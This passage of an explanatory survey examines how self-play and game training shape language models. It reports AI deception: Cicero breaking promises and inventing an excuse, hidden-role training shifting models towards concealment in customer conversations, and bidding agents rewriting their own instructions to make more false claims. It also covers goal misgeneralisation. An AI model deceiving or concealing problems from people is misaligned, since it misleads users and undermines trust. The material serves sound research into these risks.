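Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Training collapsed when the opponent made random moves. When the opponent was one of two language models, Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the trained model improved at first and then levelled off, and its benchmark gains were smaller than those from self-play.

The trained model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model kept winning about half its games against a slightly earlier version of itself. Liu and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the model was exploiting Gemini's weaknesses. But a model that was becoming a better player overall would also win more often, so the benchmark scores are better evidence that self-play helps.

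In the equivalent test by Yuan and colleagues, a model trained against a fixed expert at noughts and crosses became better at that game than the self-play model but worse at Connect Four. A model trained against a fixed poker expert scored zero in all five games it had not trained on. An invalid answer ends the game there, so the poker model may have stopped producing valid moves. The test covered only games, so it does not show whether self-play matters for mathematics.

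A model can also learn from games played by another model. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 25,000 winning games by the much larger Qwen3-32B, its benchmark average rose to 39.7%. This increase was a little over half the gain from self-play.

### Which habits carry over?

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the trained model's reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It looked for patterns in 35% of games and 45% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems call for them.

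The model shows the same habits in games and outside them, but that does not show that the games taught them, because any training that led it to write more orderly solutions might have a similar effect. The labelling of these habits can also be too loose. In one example, an early version of the model answers a question about the history of the universe in continuous text, while a later version puts the headings "Case 1" and "Case 2" above its answers to different parts of the question. The later answer is tidier, but it does not use case analysis in the mathematical sense of dividing a problem into possibilities and checking each one.

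Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that plain self-play has no way to favour reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. A model that wins a hand of poker by remembering "King beats Queen" gets the same reward as one that lists the possible cards and calculates the expected value of each action. They therefore have GPT-4 read the game records and give two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the game. If A is the difference between the result and the role's average, as before, the model now trains on

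A · φ + 0.2ψ

A win by the first player, for which A is 0.6, counts as 0.8 if both scores are 1 and as 0 if both are 0. The multiplication also applies to losses, so a loss with A = −1.4 counts as 0 if the reasoning was entirely specific to the game. The first score therefore mainly determines which games the model learns from, while the second rewards a style of reasoning whether or not the model wins.

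Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games as Liu and colleagues, and reran SPIRAL for comparison using its published code. Across the eight benchmarks that the two papers share, their scores average 33.1% for the base model, 37.5% for SPIRAL and 43.3% for Stratagem. However, Liu and colleagues had reported an average of 44.5% for SPIRAL, which is higher than Stratagem's. In the rerun, SPIRAL made no difference on AIME24 and lowered the AMC-23 score by five points, whereas the original paper reported gains of 10 and 19 points.

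Small test sets may explain part of the discrepancy. AMC-23 has 40 questions, so a difference of five points is two questions. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each AIME and AMC question. Feng and colleagues' scores all correspond to whole numbers of questions, which is consistent with a single attempt at each. Even so, the rerun makes the size of SPIRAL's effect much less certain.

Feng and colleagues also asked five people to rate how abstract the models' reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 2.48 for the base model, 3.24 for SPIRAL and 4.06 for Stratagem. SPIRAL's plain self-play evidently made the reasoning more abstract without rewarding abstraction, so the model learns more than rules like "King beats Queen". Some of Stratagem's further gain may come from its vocabulary. In one passage that Feng and colleagues mark as abstract, the model holds a jack and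 says that folding early can be a strategic way to bluff later, but it doesn't calculate anything.

### More games and stronger teachers

The three games in SPIRAL are a narrow basis for general reasoning. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write more. One model describes a game, and another writes code for its rules inside a fixed template that controls the rewards and the hidden information. A third model, from a different family, then programs the same description without seeing the first version. If the two versions ever produce different winners in a test game, the system rejects the game. This process added 26 games to the original three and created 336 variants with different rules, board sizes or notation.

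The model first learns to imitate Qwen3-32B playing these games against itself, then improves through its own self-play. There are so many variants that the model plays each one too rarely for a running average of its results to be reliable. Li and colleagues instead compare each result with a baseline that combines the average of the other recent plays of the same game with a prediction based on the rest of the collection. Their main runs weight the two equally, so if four other plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. They also adjust for how good the current position is.

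Qwen3-4B-Base's average on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after it was trained to imitate a teacher model eight times its size, and to 64.9% after self-play. Imitation therefore accounted for 17 of the 19.4 points gained. To see how much the games contributed, Li and colleagues had the same teacher solve ordinary logic, spatial and mathematics problems, and trained the model on an equal amount of that text. It scored 60.8%, compared with 60.6% after imitation on SPIRAL's three games. Most of the benefit therefore came from the teacher's written reasoning, whether or not it was about games.

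The games themselves still had some effect. After imitation, the model trained on the new games scored 45.7% in mathematics, compared with 40.6% for the one trained on ordinary problems, even though 43% of the ordinary problems were competition mathematics. But with a different base model, Mistral-Nemo, training on ordinary problems led to a score 5.8 points higher overall.

Training on a wider variety of games also raised the average, from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23, with the number of recorded games held constant. This is more direct evidence that variety helps than the comparison between XLand and hide-and-seek, because the base model and training method stayed the same.

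In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used programs separate from the language model for the self-play. They trained one program for each of four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, and the programs search much as AlphaZero does. For each position, the program's search provides a preferred move, an alternative and, where available, a likely reply. Software turns these into a written explanation and replays every move to check that it is legal.

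The language model is given only the position and writes its own answer. A frozen copy, which is also given the explanation, calculates the probability of each possible next word, and training moves the language model's probabilities towards the copy's. In effect, the language model learns to do in words the kind of look-ahead that researchers looked for inside Leela's network.

Molfetta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on games using data from an expert search. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 36.6%, and its win rate in 15 unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%. As a control, they used the same training method but took the moves and short justifications from a simple rule-based program. The control model averaged 33.9% in mathematics and had a 35% win rate in the unfamiliar games. The expert search therefore accounts for only 2.7 of the 12.5 points gained in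 mathematics.

### New ability, or better use of old ability?

Three of these projects tested Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and report the scores separately.

| Source and method | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, SPIRAL | 73.4% | 78.2% | 4.8 |
| Feng and colleagues, Stratagem | 65.8% | 76.0% | 10.2 |
| Molfetta and colleagues, search distillation | 56.4% | 74.0% | 17.6 |

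The untrained model is the same in each row, but its score varies by 17 points. The trained models' scores are within about four points of one another, and the method with the largest gain has the lowest final score. Prompts, sampling and how answers are extracted can all affect the untrained model's score, so these gains cannot be used to rank the methods.

Part of the improvement may come from learning to give an answer in the required form. In SPIRAL's tests against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained model won 17.5% of its noughts and crosses matches, fewer than a player that chose moves at random. It won 0.2% of its matches at Pig Dice, a simple dice game. Every trained version won more than 97% at Pig Dice, including one that had practised only noughts and crosses. A model that often failed to produce a legal move would show this pattern. An instruction-trained model without SPIRAL's game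 training won 57.6% of its matches across six games, close to the 59.5% won by the model trained on all three SPIRAL training games.

To test how much format mattered, Li and colleagues trained a model on the same game prompts and final answers without the reasoning. Its average score fell from 45.5% before training to 28.8%, so learning to put an answer in a box is clearly not enough to raise the score. However, this control also taught the model to answer without thinking, so it does not show how much of the full method's gain came from learning to finish a line of reasoning with a readable answer.

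Yuan and colleagues sorted their model's failures in debate on GPQA-Diamond by type. Problems such as formatting errors and repetition fell by about 7%, while failures such as ignoring another agent or drifting off task fell by 11.5%. Better formatting therefore accounted for only part of the improvement in that test.

Average accuracy, which these papers use for their main results, cannot show whether the games add any ability that the base model lacked. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving each problem in a set from 10% to 20% per attempt. Its average accuracy doubles, but with 32 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would already have solved about 97% of them at least once. Training would have made good reasoning more frequent without making new problems solvable. Comparing how many problems each model solves at least once in many attempts would be more informative.

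Liu and colleagues address one version of this objection. Earlier research had suggested that even meaningless rewards can raise a model's scores by strengthening habits it already has. Liu and colleagues tried training against random moves, which gave rewards with little connection to good play, and it did not help. It is therefore unlikely that just any reward would have produced SPIRAL's gains, but a useful reward could still work mainly by bringing out reasoning that the model had learned from text.

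The results for models with more previous training suggest the same. Molfetta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with its built-in reasoning mode switched on. Its win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 53.7% to 62.7%, but its mathematics average rose only from 74.9% to 75.0%. The model had little room to improve on MATH500, where it started at 94.4%, but it had more on the harder competitions. Llama-3.1-8B had plenty of room to improve, with a starting mathematics average of 19.5%. It also won more games after training, but its mathematics average fell slightly to 19.2%.

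## Do agents that learn to mislead in games mislead elsewhere?

Practice at Kuhn poker seemed to improve a language model's mathematics scores, but practice at bluffing could also make a model less honest. To test this, researchers would need to train an agent in a game that rewards misleading others, then put it in a different setting where it could mislead someone or tell the truth. Games in which players talk are a good place to start, because a false promise in a game is much closer to an ordinary lie than a bet on a weak hand is.

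### How Cicero combined talking and planning

The best-known agent of this kind is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. Before each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all give their orders at once. One player's army can support another's, so everyone needs allies, but nothing forces players to keep their promises.

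An equilibrium strategy guards against losses in two-player zero-sum games, but offers no such guarantee in games that involve cooperation. Seven copies of an agent might all learn to treat a certain opening move as an offer of alliance, but a human ally would not know what it meant. Bakhtin and colleagues report that an earlier self-play agent was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people, even when players did not talk to each other. In other research, agents that developed a language through self-play did well at their tasks, but people could not understand them.

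The team therefore began with 125,261 human games from the website webDiplomacy, about 40,000 of which included messages. They took a language model already trained on internet text and trained it further on the 12.9 million messages from these games. They labelled each message with an "intent", meaning the moves the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. During play, a separate planning program supplies the intent for the current turn, and the language model writes messages based on it.

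The planning program has to predict what people will do. It starts with τ(a), the probability that a player who imitates humans would choose action a, given the board and the conversation. It then adjusts this probability according to Q(a), the action's expected value for that player:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

As λ gets smaller, the prediction shifts from human habits towards the most profitable move. Suppose people in England's position support their ally 90% of the time and attack it 10%, and attacking is worth 0.2 more than supporting. The predicted chance of an attack is 12% with λ = 1 and 45% with λ = 0.1.

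Cicero chooses its own move by a similar rule, picking the move with the highest Q(a) + 0.003 · log τ(a). If people who had said the same things would keep a promise 90% of the time and break it 1% of the time, the second term favours keeping it by only about 0.014, so Cicero breaks the promise whenever it expects to gain more than that.

The value estimates came from self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. The copies exchanged no messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much compute.

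Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The organisers did not tell opponents during the games that one of the players was a program.

### Did Cicero lie?

Bakhtin and colleagues state that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Vice's *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie* explains that honesty is more useful among strong players, because their long-term plans depend on alliances. The human messages included many lies, so the team used a lie detector to select situations that seemed truthful, and learned how words correspond to moves from those.

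Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, found a series of broken promises in the game transcripts. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, it also agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, then proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

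Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than truth. The definition doesn't require an agent to have beliefs or goals of its own, so it also covers poker bluffs.

Cicero's developers explained its betrayals differently. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes one of them, Mike Lewis, as saying that Cicero was designed never to backstab intentionally but that "sometimes it changes its mind". The team said much the same on Reddit, where it answered questions as MetaAI_Official. Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, so a promise that matched its plan at first could be out of date a minute later. This could explain the broken agreements over the demilitarised zone and with Russia.

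Park and colleagues reply that a change of plan cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had planned the attack with Germany before it reassured England. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a LessWrong essay, concedes that Cicero could in theory have changed its plan before each of these messages, but calls this reading absurd. It argues that the effect on the other player matters more than what happened inside the program.

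Some of the contradictions may also have been errors. When experts checked the language model's messages in 126 situations, about 7% did not fit the planned moves. In a separate test, a filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, so at those rates a few contradictory messages would get through each game. Promises about later turns were even less reliable, because the intended moves behind them came from a model that imitated human players, not from Cicero's own planning.

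The transcripts alone are not enough to decide between these explanations. That would require knowing which intent Cicero was using when it wrote to England. The promise was false from the start if that intent already included the attack, but if the intent was to support England, Cicero changed its plan later. Under Park and colleagues' definition, Cicero deceived England in either case, but the difference matters for predicting what a similar agent would do elsewhere.

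The girlfriend excuse probably has a simpler cause. The language model was trained on messages between people, who do explain absences this way. Intents describe moves on the board, so the excuse is unlikely to have come from the planning program.

Self-play cannot have taught Cicero to write any of these messages, because its copies never talked to each other. It did provide the estimates of when attacking an ally would benefit Cicero. The developers also built in some concealment by adding a filter that blocked messages likely to reduce the value of Cicero's planned move, such as one warning a player of an attack. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) therefore attributes Cicero's deception to pursuing a goal in a game where revealing hostile plans puts players at a disadvantage, even though Cicero's developers had aimed for honesty.

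Deception may not have contributed much to Cicero's success. Park and colleagues believe that it helped Cicero win the North Sea game, in which Cicero finished with more than twice the runner-up's territory. But USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that Cicero's high score hardly changed when researchers restricted its messages or blocked them completely. Human players were also more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) also concludes that Cicero wins most games without having mastered communication.

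Cicero does not show that deception carries over to other settings either. Its planning program can only reason about Diplomacy moves, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* notes that nobody could use the system elsewhere without rebuilding much of it.

### Training language models on hidden-role games

Researchers can train a language model on a game and then test its honesty directly in ordinary conversation. He, Li and colleagues (2026) did both in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3 models on games in which a small hidden side must avoid detection by the majority. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves secretly choose a player to kill each night, and each day everyone discusses who the werewolves are and votes to execute someone.

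The models trained on Werewolves and two similar games, Undercover and Insider. The researchers kept three more games for testing. In Spyfall, a spy has to hide that they do not know a secret location. In Resistance, spies try to join missions and make them fail. In Chameleon, one player has to give a clue to a secret word without knowing the word. If caught, that player can still win by guessing it.

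The main model, Qwen3-4B, first learned to imitate the turns of winning players in 292 games played by three stronger models, then learned from the results of its own games through reinforcement learning. In those games, it controlled one player, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model controlled its teammates, and another language model, Gemma-3-27B, controlled the opposing side.

The model played each starting position eight times, and training compared the results. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a model that wins two of eight games averages −0.5. Subtracting that average from each result and dividing by the spread of the results gives each win a weight of about 1.7 and each loss about −0.6. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the winning games more likely.

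The game's rules gave some players a reason to deceive, and the model had successful examples to imitate. Apart from a penalty for unreadable moves, the reward depended only on who won, so the model gained nothing directly by lying or telling the truth.

After 180 training updates, Qwen3-4B won 81.1% of matches in the three games it had trained on, up from 56.7% after imitation alone. In the three unfamiliar games, its win rate rose from 39.7% to 54.4%. He and colleagues also tested it against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not faced in training, and the results across all six games were very different for the two sides.

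| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden side, training opponent | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden side, unseen opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |
| Majority side, training opponent | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| Majority side, unseen opponent | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |

Over the first 180 updates, the majority side gained about 16 points against either opponent. The hidden side gained 22.5 points against the training opponent but nothing against the unseen one. He et al. conclude that the learned deception was adapted to the training opponent, much as the ring adversary's tricks were adapted to KataGo. The unseen opponent's strength alone would not explain the results, because the majority side improved against it. But the test used only one unseen opponent, and combining six games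 could hide gains in some and losses in others.

The hidden side carried some of its skill to new games against the training opponent. After 180 updates, it won 52 of 60 games as the spies in Resistance and 58 of 60 as the Chameleon. Some of this skill did not involve talking. The spies sabotaged 98% of their missions, compared with 64% after imitation, and players caught as the Chameleon became better at guessing the secret word.

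Longer training undid much of this. After 240 updates, the spies won only 27 games and the Chameleon 40. In one game, a caught Chameleon said it needed to eat some cheese, then guessed its own clue as the secret word.

The training games also did little to improve bluffing in general. He et al. tested models of three sizes on 17 competitive games. The models' ratings rose mainly in hidden-role games, and their results in the bluffing category did not change significantly.

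### A change in how the hidden side deceives

To find out how the models deceived, He and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, label their public statements. It could see every player's role and private information, but not which stage of training the statements came from. The hidden side accused players it knew to be innocent in 22% of its statements after imitation, 34% after 180 updates and 40% after 240. Statements of facts that it knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%. (This second measure excludes Undercover, where the hidden player often copies the majority's descriptions, although its own word is different.)

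For a spy, accusing another player is usually safer than making a false claim about the game. Other players can check the record if the spy lies about how it voted on a mission, but they cannot disprove its claim that someone's behaviour seems suspicious. A model that learns only from wins could come to prefer such accusations because they are less likely to get it caught.

The hidden side also avoided attention by copying its opponents. After 120 updates, 45% of its statements closely copied something an opponent had said. In one game of Chameleon, the hidden player repeated one citizen's clue and then another citizen's accusation, and the group voted out an innocent player. By 240 updates, only 3% of the hidden side's statements were close copies.

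### Honesty outside the games

He and colleagues then tested the models on AI-LieDar, a set of simulated conversations in which an AI assistant has a reason to hide bad news. In one, the human asks about a product with a faulty zipper. The assistant can admit the fault, avoid the subject or say there are no known problems. The researchers used 290 conversations, and the language model GPT-6-Luna played the human and judged the answers. A "partial lie" is an answer that conceals the problem or is deliberately vague about it.

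| Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Between the end of imitation training and the 240th update, outright falsehoods fell from about 47% of conversations to 31%, while partial lies rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly. Training on game results therefore changed the kind of deception much more than the amount. A similar change happened on the hidden side, where accusations replaced checkable falsehoods.

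Counting both kinds of lie, the untrained model misled the user most often, in 84.5% of conversations, compared with 73.8% after imitation and 76.1% after 240 updates. These results do not support the idea that practice at deception makes an honest assistant dishonest.

The change in honesty also did not simply follow the hidden side's skill at deceiving opponents. The hidden side's win rate peaked at 74.4% after 180 updates, when the model still told outright falsehoods in 40.1% of the AI-LieDar conversations. By 240 updates, falsehoods had fallen to 30.8% of conversations, but the hidden side was also winning less often.

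It is also unclear which part of the training caused the change. The model played on the majority side too, where it had to avoid revealing secrets such as the word in Chameleon, which could also have made it more guarded in conversation. After reinforcement learning, it took no action on about 4% of its AI-LieDar turns, compared with 0.1% after imitation, and some of these silences may have counted as concealment. A better test would be to train one copy only on the hidden side and another only on the majority side, then compare them on AI-LieDar. Repeating the training several times would also help, because He and colleagues tracked these changes in deception through one main training run.

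The experiment is evidence about rewarding game results, but it provides little evidence about self-play because the opponent never changed in the main run. He et al. also tried having one model control both sides. After 40 updates without playing Gemma, this version won 68.6% of the training games, but it collapsed near the 90th update, when its answers ran on until they reached the length limit. Restarting it did not help. The team reports no AI-LieDar results for this version.

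Liu and colleagues had found the opposite in two-player games, where self-play worked better than training against a fixed opponent. The difference could come from the number of players, the strength of the opponent or details of the training, so neither result shows which approach is better in general.

### Vagueness without any training

Language models can also be evasive in games without having trained on them. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* with Llama 3.2 playing every character. Crewmates complete tasks on a map while impostors secretly kill them, and the survivors hold meetings to vote out suspects. The prompt gave each model its role and explained the goal, but nobody told the impostors to lie, and no model learned from its results.

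Another language model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, such as a player saying they were near the scene but did not really see what happened. It classified 2.2% as outright falsehoods, 0.7% as concealment and the rest as unclassifiable. None of these forms of deception reliably predicted which side won.

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but leaves vagueness as a low-risk alternative. If so, the partial lies in AI-LieDar may reflect a tendency that many language models already have and that reinforcement learning may have strengthened.

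The 91.2% figure may overstate the amount of deliberate evasion. Equivocation was also the main form of deception Gemini labelled among crewmates, who had no secret role to hide, so it may have counted ordinary uncertainty as deception. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 statements agreed on only 73% of them.

The study also found more equivocation in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections usually have more meetings, and so more opportunities to equivocate. The number of equivocal statements as a share of all statements would be a better measure than the total.

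### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Models can also improve at deception between games without any change to their weights. In *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026), the prompt gives one player the role of Jester, who wins only if the others vote them out, and so has to look guilty while being innocent. After each game, the model writes down what worked, and the next Jester reads these notes. DeepSeek-V3.1 won three of ten games as the Jester without notes and seven of ten with them. In a larger test with GPT-4.1, with roles changing at random between games, the Jester's win rate rose from 62.5% to 93.3%.

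Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied a similar process in simulated business. Two agents bid for a contract, and each has a private profile describing its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only the agents' claims, and an auditor, who compares those claims with the profiles. After a session, an agent reviews it and rewrites its own instructions. The experiment covered 50 contracts and six language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

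The agents were already deceptive before they rewrote their instructions, making at least one false claim in 84–94% of single-round bids even without permission to deceive. After GPT-5 rewrote its instructions with no guidance about honesty, its win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. Competition therefore seems to have refined a habit the models already had.

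Ying and colleagues describe deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but each agent rewrote its instructions only once. Stability would mean the agents kept deceiving over many rounds, even when others tried different strategies.

In other versions of the experiment, the researchers encouraged agents to be either honest or deceptive when rewriting their instructions. Gemini won every contract after honesty-guided rewriting, which suggests that deception was not necessary to win, but the auditor's counts make this result harder to interpret. The honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi agents made false claims on fewer turns but more false claims per session, about 5.3 to 5.4 compared with roughly 3.7 after unguided rewriting. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as greater rhetorical effort, but they define it as a count of deceptive claims, and by that definition these agents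 were not honest.

Ying and colleagues tested generalisation by applying instructions developed for one contract to nine others. With deception-guided instructions, Gemini and Qwen won all nine. With honesty-guided instructions, Qwen won six of the nine (67%). Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers more easily because honest arguments have to fit the particular contract. That is plausible, but all ten contracts had the same format, the same kind of client and the same reason to exaggerate. The test therefore shows transfer between versions of one task, and does not show how the agents would behave when nobody was competing.

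### An experiment still to run

None of these studies trained a model by self-play and then tested its honesty outside the game. Cicero's self-play involved no conversation, the *Among Us* models did not learn, and the bidding agents changed only their instructions. The closest study is by He and colleagues, but their AI-LieDar results come from a model trained against a fixed opponent. The self-play experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues tested reasoning and play in other games, but not honesty.

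Researchers could run a simple first test with Liu and colleagues' models, because one copy trained only on Kuhn poker and another only on noughts and crosses, where nobody can bluff. They could put both copies, and the model before game training, through AI-LieDar. If the poker copy lied more often than the noughts and crosses copy, practice at bluffing would be a likely cause, provided the difference reappeared when they repeated the training. If both copies changed in the same way, the cause would more likely be something both kinds of training share, such as a new style of writing.

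## How far can a developer predict what such an agent will learn?

The experiment with the poker and noughts-and-crosses copies would be worth running because nobody can predict its result. Other facts about a self-play agent are much easier to predict.

### From exact rates to unknown exploits

Developers can predict most precisely what an agent will learn in games small enough to solve completely. In Kuhn poker, they can calculate Ben's bluffing rate of one in three by arithmetic alone, and an agent trained by a method that converges should end up close to it. But Anna can bet the jack at any rate from zero to one in three, provided that she bets the king three times as often and calls with the queen at her jack rate plus one-third. All these strategies lose 1/18 of a chip per hand against best play, so a developer could not tell from the rules which one she would learn.

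In larger games, nobody can calculate the rates, but a developer can still predict the kind of tactic from what each player can see and what kind of opponent the agent faces. If both players see the whole board, they have nothing to bluff about. Against a copy that keeps learning, single threats stop working, while moves with several purposes stay useful. Traps work against an opponent that repeats its mistakes, as they did for Leela's odds bots. If players have hidden information, opponents can easily infer what an agent knows if it never misleads them, so a strong agent will almost certainly bluff.

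These predictions are about which tactics would be rewarded, and training may not find those tactics. For example, Baker and colleagues' hiders never learned to lock the ramps away when they were trained with much smaller batches of experience.

When a strong agent plays a complex game, the result is easier to predict than the moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who was once told by an editor that nobody could write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. By building a program that played better than they did, its programmers therefore gave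 up the ability to predict its moves unaided, even as they became more confident that it would win.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. You would forecast any single move the same way for both players but expect different results over a whole game. If you give bad moves a total probability of 5% on each turn, RandomBlue has an 87% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. You would expect Deep Blue to avoid nearly all bad moves, even though you could not say what it would play instead.

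The principle limits what developers can work out in advance. They can still run a finished program on a position and see which move it makes. The principle doesn't cover games so simple that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses.

Predictions of the result can fail too. KataGo usually lost to an adversary of novice rank, which anyone would have expected it to beat. A surprising move can also be a mistake, as when KataGo left its ring of stones undefended, although Arbital treats a surprising move by Deep Blue as a sign that the move is better than you thought. A developer can rely on an expected win only against opponents similar to those the agent has already beaten.

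Specific exploits are the hardest to predict. KataGo's weakness to rings and the seekers' box-riding both became known only after training. A developer who predicted such a flaw would normally fix it, so most remaining flaws are ones nobody thought of.

### Many policies can earn the same reward

Anna's choice of bluffing rate does not affect her expected result against best play. In a cooperative game, a similarly arbitrary choice can determine whether two agents can work together at all. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they score a point if they choose the same one. An agent trained with a copy of itself settles on one lever, and the pair scores every time. Any of the ten would do, so a developer cannot predict the choice from the rules, and two agents trained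 separately will usually choose different levers.

Hu and colleagues found the same problem in the cooperative card game Hanabi. They trained 12 agents with the same self-play method, using four network designs and three random starts for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. The agents had developed private codes during training. In one pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

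A training method called Other-Play shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player, so a code tied to one colour no longer works. This raised the average score between separately trained agents to 15.32, and agents paired with their own copies did almost as well as before. In a version of the lever game where one lever is worth 0.9 points, agents trained with Other-Play choose that lever, because it is the only one they can both single out without having trained together. The method makes agents easier to predict by removing some of the arbitrary choices from training.

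In two-player zero-sum games, separately trained agents can be equally strong and have different habits, because every pairing of equilibrium strategies has the same expected result. Separate training runs of AlphaZero, for example, produced different preferences about the Berlin Defence. A developer therefore can't tell from an agent's scores which openings, traps or bluffs it uses.

### Keeping the skill but not the goal

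Several goals can also fit the same reward during training but lead to different behaviour later. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study a failure they call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts capably in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded.

The main example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned something closer to going right.

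When the coin appeared in a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level. Their agent still went for coins anywhere in the level.

Exceptions can still be too rare to help. Suppose the coin is out of place in 1% of levels, and an agent that always runs right misses it there. The agent averages 9.9 points out of a possible 10, so ordinary training does little to correct it. In those levels, however, its regret (the gap between the best possible reward and its own) is the full 10 points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their largest expected regret, which would give the rare levels more weight. The paper proves that this approach is robust to goal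 misgeneralisation in the class of problems it defines, whereas maximising the average reward is not if the exceptions are rare enough.

A developer may not be able to predict what an agent will do from its value estimates. Langosco and colleagues changed the wall at the end of the CoinRun level so that the agent could pass through it. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, instead of stopping just in front, where the coin had usually been and its value estimate was highest.

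In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned points only for the chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and when it was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. An agent that had learned to bluff because bluffing won games might also go on misleading others when this no longer helped, but the experiment does not test that, because the key-collecting agent had no opponent.

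KataGo's trouble with rings is a different kind of failure, because it was still playing to win and lost by misjudging the position. To predict how an agent will behave in a new setting, a developer has to know both whether it will still be skilled there and what it will use that skill to do.

### Reward as a cause of behaviour

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues against predicting a trained agent's behaviour by assuming that it wants reward. In one example, a person presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the AI to bin the rubbish, such as recognising it and picking it up. The AI may later work out that it could press the button itself. But training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button, so Turner sees no reason to assume that the AI would press it.

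Turner disputes the argument that training should produce agents that aim for reward because it keeps the agents that get the most of it. He says training favours whatever goes along with reward just as strongly. If the goal in a game is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. The CoinRun agent fits this account, because it ran past the reward to reach a place where the reward used to be.

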